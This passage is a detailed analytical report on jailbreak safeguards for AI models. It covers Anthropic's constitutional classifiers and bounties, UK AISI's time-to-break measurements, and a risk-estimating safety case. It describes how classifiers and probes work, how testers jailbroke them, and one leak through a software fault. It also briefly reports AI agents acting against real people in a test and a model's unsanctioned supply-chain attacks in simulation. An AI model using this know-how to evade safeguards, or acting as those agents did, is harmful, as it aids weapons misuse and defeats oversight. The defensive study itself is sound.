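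A language model without guardrails then writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers use software to translate and rephrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors. They then train smaller language models to tell harmful content from harmless content. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for cases of real misuse.

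In the original design, one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates

p(the full answer is harmful | the tokens written so far)

and stops the answer if this probability exceeds a set threshold. In training, the researchers give every partial answer the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognise where an answer is heading. This lets users read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

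### What the research prototype withstood

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took part actively over two months. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They told the testers how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak.

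To show that they had a universal jailbreak, the testers had to get answers to ten CBRN questions with one technique. An answer counted toward the prizes if an automated grader, which looked for specific details, gave it at least half the points of an answer from a model without guardrails.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as a model without guardrails gives. Combining all of one person's reports raised the best result at this stricter standard to six.

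One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. Red-teaming has to cover the surrounding system as well as the classifier, because a good classifier can still fail when that system is faulty.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any commercial service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks instead of people. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research.

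The practical version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

The best figures from the two experiments come from different systems, so it would be wrong to combine them. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused 44% of traffic, while the one with few extra refusals had been tested only against prepared attacks.

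### How the public challenge ended

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a classifier-guarded model online and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got it to answer all eight in the first five days. By the end, 339 people had got it to answer the first question and four had got it to answer all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The attempts took about 3,700 hours in total.

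The safeguards report adds that each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed earned about 70% as many points as a railfree model's answers. Anthropic cites this gap as evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful, but concedes that much of it probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the railfree model's, 4.8 to 4.4.

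Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while a novice would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week and did not ban people for repeated attempts. But a real attacker could spend months on the task. The challenge showed that skilled people could break this version in about a working week, a more useful finding than the earlier failure to break the prototype.

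### What Anthropic deployed with Opus 4

The classifiers released with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic had set them to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company warned that they might be less robust as a result. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3, they initially covered only biological weapons. The public challenge, which was the best-documented human test, had been about chemical weapons, which the released classifiers did not yet cover.

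For the release version, Anthropic published mostly automated results. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype. These are good results against known attacks, but they don't show how well the classifiers would block the new attacks that people will look for in response.

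People did attack the release version through another bounty. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the new classifiers. The programme started with the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and moved to Opus 4 on release day. The safeguards report mentions "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks from this and other red-teaming, and says the company had found remedies for all of them. It doesn't state how many people took part or how long they spent.

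The participants can't supply the missing details because Anthropic's bounty rules require a non-disclosure agreement that covers jailbreaks (even patched ones), the test questions and details of the classifiers.

One experiment tested whether a jailbreak would help people plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical training, but none in biology, into three equal groups. One group had the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had the safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

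This is stronger evidence than a count of blocked prompts. But the trial tested only one jailbreak, and groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

The company also relied on patching jailbreaks quickly. It trained a classifier on variations of older attacks, and the success rate of attacks from a later period fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier raised the false positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

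Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. The company considered this tolerable because it believed that a novice would need help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked for a few days would not be enough. This forecast could not include jailbreaks that their discoverers kept secret.

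### What later versions changed

The original design could miss answers that look harmless until they are read together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. The paper then added a lighter classifier in front, so that the exchange classifier had to examine only about a tenth of the traffic.

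The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it reads and writes:

probe score = w · a + b

Here *a* stands for the model's internal numbers at a given token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. When the average is high enough, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, a full classifier also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

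In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The figures come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
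| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly adds less compute than the 2025 research version. Anthropic puts the addition at about 1% when the system guards Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the research version. The same summary reports that refusals fell 87% from the research version's rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the earlier system in the table, they fell by only about a third.

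The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no more robust than the first in the table, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They would then have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time, assuming that discoveries are independent. The testers' rewards and questions also changed during the testing.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of testing on the final one. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find some for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty may therefore find nothing because it attracted the wrong testers.

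The work does support one claim that Anthropic made when it replaced the policy in February 2026: that the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards.

### Narrow scope as a strength and a limit

Testers can check a promise to block detailed help with certain weapons. They can write representative questions, count the answers that get through, and compare them with the answers of a model without safeguards. Nobody can test a promise to block all dangerous answers, because nobody can list them all. A narrow filter also affects fewer ordinary users, so they have less reason to look for a way around it.

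The same narrowness limits what a company can claim. On a broad set of harmful requests, the ASL-3 safeguards raised Opus 4's rate of harmless responses only from 98.43% to 98.76%. They blocked every harmful answer about biology in that test, but most of the requests concerned other subjects, such as cyberattacks and violent speech. Anthropic said in its announcement that the safeguards did not aim to cover subjects outside CBRN, non-universal jailbreaks, or single facts that anyone could look up.

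The exclusion of narrower jailbreaks is the most debatable. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's answer assumes the attacker is a novice who needs dozens of reliable answers and can't tell a good one from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

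The steps may not be independent, though, and an attacker can look elsewhere for whatever the model withholds. Someone with training might need help with only one or two steps, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough. Difficulty also varied by question in the prototype test, where over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest. Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance, but thought such cases less likely.

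A safeguard's scope also includes the models and users it covers. As of September 2025, Anthropic had applied these classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. Sonnet 4 did not have them, although people using it in the planning trial had scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic also exempted some vetted organisations from the classifiers.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that its classifiers made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. Skilled people needed dozens of hours to break an early version. The evidence is weaker for the classifiers released with Opus 4, because the published human tests that state the number of people and hours were done on other versions. It also doesn't show that the model was safe against experts who needed only a little help, or against misuse outside the few subjects the filters cover.

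## The UK AI Security Institute: how long experts need to break a safeguard

Most of the testing behind Opus 4's filters took place in programmes that Anthropic ran. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023, tests the safeguards of several companies and records how long its experts need to break them. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has roughly 100 staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

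### Access, testers and the definition of a break

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way to inform governments about the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI in September 2025. AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

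The testers get far more access than a customer would. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which also covers AISI's American counterpart. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and OpenAI switched off its account bans for the tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including design documents, its classifiers' scores, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected.

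Developers repair safeguards between rounds of testing. AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and AISI then tested them again. A universal jailbreak found by government testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching only that attack.

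AISI counts a universal jailbreak as a success only if it produces answers, across a range of forbidden requests, that are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, contrasts this kind of repeatable method with a model making a single toxic remark.

The attack also has to defeat the whole system. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, experts who persisted could get the model itself to give forbidden answers, but OpenAI reports that a separate classifier caught the most serious cases. In those cases, a tester who looked only at the model would have recorded a break, although the answer would not have reached a user.

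### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but some systems' safeguards had become much harder to break. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system's protection against biological misuse. Breaking the same kind of protection in a system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

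In the full version of its report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives success rates of 98% for the older attack and 89% for the newer one. These rates measure how often the model complied. AISI warns that they don't show whether the model's information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Other comparisons showed similar gaps. The table combines the report's figures with those in Davies's talk.

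| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Company (biological misuse, both models recent) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Kind of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in their defences and which products they choose to protect. Some classifiers cover only biology, which makes harmful answers on other subjects much easier to get. Coverage was patchy even within a single category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Developers of open-weight models also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

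More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). A company therefore can't treat a model's general ability as evidence that its safeguards are strong.

The exact multiples are uncertain because AISI gives only one time for each system and no range. If two systems were equally hard to break and breaks occurred at random, one would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5% of comparisons, and at least ten times as long in about 18%. The need to invent a new attack, when a known one had been enough before, is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold figure. AISI notes that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and subjects one measures.

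In the clearest result from 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, as OpenAI reports in the model's April system card. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted step by step. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes in the table for requests outside biology, which suggests that OpenAI had put serious effort into its cyber safeguards. But the two tests used different requests and possibly different companies' models.

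OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its own external red-teaming campaigns. This result shows that the company had dealt with the attacks it knew about, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find another.

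AISI also took part in testing Claude Fable 5. It later paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one test acted against real people, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most testing.

### What expert time measures

A pass-or-fail test would have given every system in the December report the same result. Recording the time distinguishes a system that anyone can break with a trick they looked up from one that takes a specialist a working day to break. Time is also a suitable measure because AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but thinks they can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare.

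Still, Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the same safeguard could take very different times to break under different conditions. The time depends partly on the tester's skill, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Prior knowledge affects these times just as much. The ten-minute attack was quick because someone else had already published the weakness. AISI's experts also bring techniques from two years of earlier tests, and the hours recorded for the next system don't include that preparation. Once a seven-hour attack is published, the next person may need only minutes to use it, so the figure measures only the time needed to discover an attack.

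Testers work faster when they can see the classifier's scores, because they can tell whether a change to an attack has helped. An ordinary user may see only that the system blocked the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that access to its monitors' reasoning and other private information helped AISI find failures that would have been much harder for real attackers to find.

Account bans could make an attack that took seven hours with bans switched off take much longer in practice. According to OpenAI, AISI thought towards the end of the 2025 testing that developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. Those flags would probably have led to a ban on a normal account. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time bans would add.

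In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that software can generate universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. This helps attackers. When they use such software, expert hours leave out much of the effort, because a person may work for an afternoon while computers search for days. For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search for universal jailbreaks. The search would have taken a single A100 about 80 years.

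Money can measure human and computer effort together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, up to an estimated cost of $14,000, so that figure is a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking either model. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300.

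### What it means to find no jailbreak

AISI has broken every system it tested, but companies sometimes report long tests in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. What such a result shows depends on how long the testers tried. The simplest calculation assumes that breaks occur at random at a constant rate, written λ (lambda), per hour of testing. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no break) = e^(−λT)

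To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for λ:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The 95% upper bound is the highest break rate at which at least one test in 20 would end without a break. After 1,000 hours of testing without a break, the bound is about 0.003 breaks per hour, or one every 334 hours on average. The true average time between breaks could be much longer, but the test can't rule out 334 hours.

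That is weaker protection than "1,000 hours without a jailbreak" suggests. If finding a jailbreak takes 334 hours on average, an attacker as good as the testers would have about an 11% chance of finding one in a 40-hour week. To show an average of at least 1,000 hours, a company would need about 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak. For the final version of Anthropic's improved classifiers, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, so the same calculation gives a minimum average of about 580 hours.

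Even these figures hold only if the rate stays constant. Testers may try their best ideas early, in which case later hours add less information than the formula assumes. They may also spend weeks building a tool that can't break the safeguard until it is finished, and a test that stops just before then makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, so a spring test with no successful attacks may be a poor guide to the rate in autumn.

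The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies repair safeguards during testing. If testers spend 600 hours on one version and 400 on a substantially changed one, only the 400 hours clearly apply to the product that users get, which lowers the minimum average from 334 hours to 134. AISI had no valid test of GPT-5.5's final configuration, so its work sets no bound on that version.

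Some testers' hours are also worth more than others. If 900 of 1,000 hours come from people with no realistic chance of success, only 100 hours are useful, and the minimum average time to break the safeguard is about 33 hours. Anthropic's bounty shows that the choice of testers matters, because its participants missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts then found.

The testers must also resemble the attackers the company wants to stop. The measured rate can be too high if testers have private information or bans are disabled, and too low if real attackers have more time, computing power or motivation than the testers. These errors won't necessarily cancel out.

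Finally, a reported count of zero jailbreaks may not mean that testers found nothing. They might keep a jailbreak secret, or find one that works on only some requests and so doesn't count as universal. A statement that nobody found a jailbreak is much more informative if the company also gives the definition of success, the version tested, the testers' experience and tools, and the hours spent on that version.

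### What the public learns

In its December figures, AISI doesn't say which company's model took 30 minutes to break and which took five hours, although a customer or legislator might want that information most. It leaves out the names of models and companies because it wants to illustrate general trends, not compare developers. It also acknowledges that it sometimes tests models before release or with different safeguards from the public version. Naming a model without specifying the version tested could therefore mislead people about the product on sale.

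The New York Times reports that AISI has no regulatory power, doesn't receive information about how companies train their leading models, and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Testing also requires the company's consent, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part or can release the model anyway.

Shakeel Hashim made this argument about GPT-5.5 in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), objecting that a private company made the final decision. AISI had found a serious weakness but couldn't verify the repair, and OpenAI didn't have to wait until AISI could, so the public had to rely on the company's word. Hashim didn't claim that the model was dangerous, and he accepted that the repair might be sound and that monitoring and bans gave extra protection.

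The best argument for the institute's approach is the access companies give it. An outsider who tests only the public product can't see classifier scores or examine a safeguard before release, so they may miss weaknesses that a company could have fixed. Davies told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also cites stronger safeguards as a benefit of close collaboration. Companies might offer less access if AISI published a ranking from every test, although AISI doesn't give this as its reason for leaving out names.

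Withholding names is harder to justify than withholding methods, at least once a company has repaired the flaw. FAR.AI names the models in its ranking, and AISI sometimes publishes unflattering results about a named model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. Those tests concerned the model's own behaviour, not jailbreaks, but they show that a company can give AISI early access and still be named in the results. After a safeguard is repaired, AISI could publish the model, the version and the hours needed to break the safeguard, without describing the attack.

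AISI's tests support the claim that some companies made their safeguards against biological misuse much harder to break between 2024 and 2025, though skilled testers still broke every system they tried. The tests don't show how long a real attacker would need. The figures that don't name a company can't support any one company's claim about its product, and the six-hour result for GPT-5.5 applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed.

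## A worked safety case: from red-team effort to an estimate of risk

AISI's tests show how long an expert needs to break a safeguard. A company deciding whether to release a model also has to know whether that is long enough to deter attackers. Seven hours might deter nearly all of them or hardly any. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, but the benchmark measures only how much a system's safe behaviour deteriorates under attack.

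The example safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025 shows one way to turn hours of red-teaming into an estimate of risk. Three of its six authors worked at AISI, including Davies. The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper offers a method but no evidence about any real product.

### The claim and the attackers it covers

The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm a year. It chooses the kind of harm, the unit (deaths or dollars, for instance) and the limit, which the paper calls T. It then has to defend three claims:

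- The assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The safeguards keep the risk from that route below T, provided the company follows its own procedures.
- The company will keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the product.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Their work counts as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The paper doesn't specify how a novice would cause harm, though some of its supporting evidence concerns people trying to make pathogens.

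The evidence for the first claim is experts' judgement of capability test results. That judgement matters a lot because the calculation that follows leaves out skilled attackers, governments and every other route.

### How the red team measures effort

Threat specialists write a set of requests that covers each stage of the route, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, which could otherwise tune its filters to the test.

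The developer then recruits contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and opens a public bounty. Testers may word requests however they like, start with the easiest and use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after a given number of hours.

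The shape of the curve matters as well as the total. A universal jailbreak might take 100 hours to find and then work on every request, while narrow jailbreaks might take two hours for each of 50 requests. Both approaches take 100 hours for all 50 requests, but someone who needs only five answers would spend 100 hours on the universal jailbreak and ten on the narrow ones.

Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. A second team estimates that time by getting new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts, each of which takes ten hours to replace, the tester's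 score is 100 hours.

### From hours to expected harm

Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the harm done by each success (*D*) and how long people keep trying. They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who invests *t* hours will succeed, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *f*(*t*) describes how many people stop after each length of time. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the model uses the unprotected model's success curve, evidently a misprint.) The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without any model.

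The red team's results enter by stretching the time an attacker needs:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many an attacker makes per hour, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards for that many requests. Suppose a project needs 50 requests, spread over 400 hours of work, and getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours. The attacker then needs 500 hours to reach the same chance of success as 400 hours with an unprotected model.

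The equation can overstate how well safeguards work. If evading them takes extremely long, the calculated chance of success falls below that of someone with no model, because the equation assumes that attackers never give up on the assistant. A real attacker could go back to books and search engines, so a developer should not let the estimate fall below the risk without the model.

### An example with invented figures

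The figures in this example are invented, and the calculation is simpler than the paper's. It treats the safeguards as a single hurdle and ignores the time that people lose on it. Suppose that:

- 100 people a year make a serious attempt.
- Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 1% chance with its full help.
- Each success does $1 billion of damage.
- 60% would spend more than 10 hours looking for a jailbreak, 30% more than 30 hours, and 5% more than 100 hours. Those who give up carry on without the model.

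The added harm is then

100 × share who get through × (1% − 0.1%) × $1 billion = share who get through × $900 million

| Time to a jailbreak | Share who get through | Expected successes a year | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | none | 0.10 | none |
| 100 hours | 5% | 0.145 | $45 million |
| 10 hours | 60% | 0.64 | $540 million |
| Minutes, after publication | 100% | 1.00 | $900 million |

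If the company's limit is $100 million a year, it can release the model when a jailbreak takes 100 hours but not when it takes ten. The tenfold increase in effort cuts the added harm by a factor of twelve, but only because this example assumes that few attackers would persist past 100 hours. If 30% of them would, the added harm would be $270 million, which is over the limit. The decision depends on whether more than about 11% would persist that long, which red-teaming can't measure.

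Publishing a jailbreak removes nearly all the protection at once, because everyone can then use what took one person 100 hours to develop. The harm could be greater than the table shows, since news of a working jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts doubled to 200, the expected number of successes would be two a year instead of the original 0.1, and the added harm would be $1.9 billion.

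### Keeping the estimate true after release

Red-teaming before release can't cover jailbreaks published later, so Clymer and colleagues include the developer's conduct after release in their argument. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T, and it continues red-teaming afterwards. Testers may spend months on one search, and they also monitor social media and black markets. If the developer forecasts that risk will exceed T, it has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

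Whether repairing a jailbreak within a month is fast enough depends on how quickly an attacker can use it. If harm follows immediately, a month of open access in the invented example adds $75 million. The other eleven months add about $41 million, bringing the year's total to $116 million, which is over the limit. A repair within a week would keep the total to about $61 million. Anthropic's forecast for Opus 4 allowed for a publicly known, highly effective jailbreak on up to 73 days a year, which would bring the total in this example to $216 million.

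The harm would be smaller if, as Anthropic assumed, novices need help for weeks or months. The paper tests this with a simulation in which attempts start at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. After that, each attacker continues from where they were, as fast as an unprotected model would allow. With the paper's example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

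That reasoning suits biological misuse better than hacking. The authors concede that their argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, when there are many ways to cause it, or when the harm can occur within days. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

The figures about attackers are the hardest to get. Nobody can observe how many people would attempt a rare crime or when they would give up, so the developer asks experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, a convenience sample. Each expert gave a best guess and the highest and lowest plausible values for each quantity. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, then revised them. One model of ransomware attacks on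 smaller businesses required 50 estimates from each expert, and the researchers skipped some quantities to reduce the work.

Such a procedure can make the guesses more careful, but it can't supply missing data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula of attempts, chance of success and harm. For cybercrime, where there are at least past losses to count, they start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

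Errors in these inputs also multiply. If the number of attempts, the share who persist and the harm per success are each twice as high as the experts thought, $45 million becomes $360 million.

Experiments can improve the estimate of one input, the chance that an attack succeeds with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should measure uplift directly by studying people as they use a model. Researchers can run such trials on individual steps or harmless substitutes, but they cannot ethically run the full attack.

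Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. This is a fair defence of using the model to find out which inputs matter, such as the 11% in the invented example, but a weaker one of using its output to approve a release when some plausible inputs put the estimate above the limit and others put it below.

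Skilled attackers are a separate problem. Suppose two experts join the 100 novices each year, the model raises the experts' chance of success from 5% to 20%, and both would keep trying for more than 100 hours. The experts add $300 million of expected harm. Raising the time to a jailbreak from 10 to 100 hours cuts the harm that the novices add from $540 million to $45 million, but it doesn't reduce the harm that the experts add. The paper limits its scope by requiring the developer to show separately that the assistant adds no serious risk except through novices. That might be true if experts gain little from the model, but showing it requires evidence from experts, which trials with novices can't provide.

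Testers may also try less hard than attackers, because they may get bored or work for a company that wants to release its product. If testers need 100 hours but a determined attacker needs only 30, the added harm in the example is $270 million instead of $45 million. The paper proposes paying testers bonuses for success, ensuring they hold no shares in the company, and replacing contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters set to block less.

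Some of the paper's rules already favour the testers, who can choose the easiest requests and, as in Anthropic's public challenge, find out whether each answer was good enough. These rules probably shorten the measured time, which makes the estimate more cautious, but no one knows whether they make up for any lack of motivation among the testers.

Of the paper's assumptions, rapid repair depends most on trust. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is the developer's own policy. The paper calls the month arbitrary and suggests practising the response before release, like a fire drill. A drill would show whether engineers can repair a filter in time, but not whether the company would withdraw a profitable product if they failed. The limit holds only if the company would withdraw it.

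The company also can't fix jailbreaks it doesn't know about. The paper has it buy jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay, but this misses any that an attacker finds and keeps secret. If someone steals the model's weights, the company can't fix the stolen copy. The paper judges in a single line that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgment needs separate evidence if the model is valuable enough to steal.

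### The UK principles and DeepMind's two routes

The safety case builds on a more general procedure that the AI Security Institute published in February 2025. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, then describes its plan for three kinds of protection: those that stop a user from getting harmful answers, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the first two working over time. It then gathers evidence, and outsiders either test the safeguards or review the developer's own tests. It plans regular reassessment and finally explains why all this is sufficient. The institute would like developers to share that explanation with outside reviewers and publish it, redacted if necessary.

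*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the paper behind this procedure, includes a template of questions for developers to answer. The procedure doesn't set how strong a safeguard has to be, so a company could choose an easy requirement, test it properly and pass. The safety case makes that harder because the developer has to state its limit as an amount of harm and show how the test result relates to it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several possible ways to do this.

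Google DeepMind's strategy allows a developer to argue either that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or that safeguards prevent people from using its ability to do it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already described both kinds of argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked out the inability argument for cyberattacks.

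An inability argument depends on whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, and it doesn't need an estimate of how patient attackers are. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised a model's results on a set of cybersecurity tests by up to 20 times, with techniques such as tool use and step-by-step reasoning. They say it remains an open question how much such effort is enough.

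Inability is the more natural argument for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Meta used this argument in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It tested whether the model could design and troubleshoot biological experiments and do work directly related to harmful agents or stand-ins for them. Meta concluded that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of the chemical and biological catastrophes described in its safety policy.

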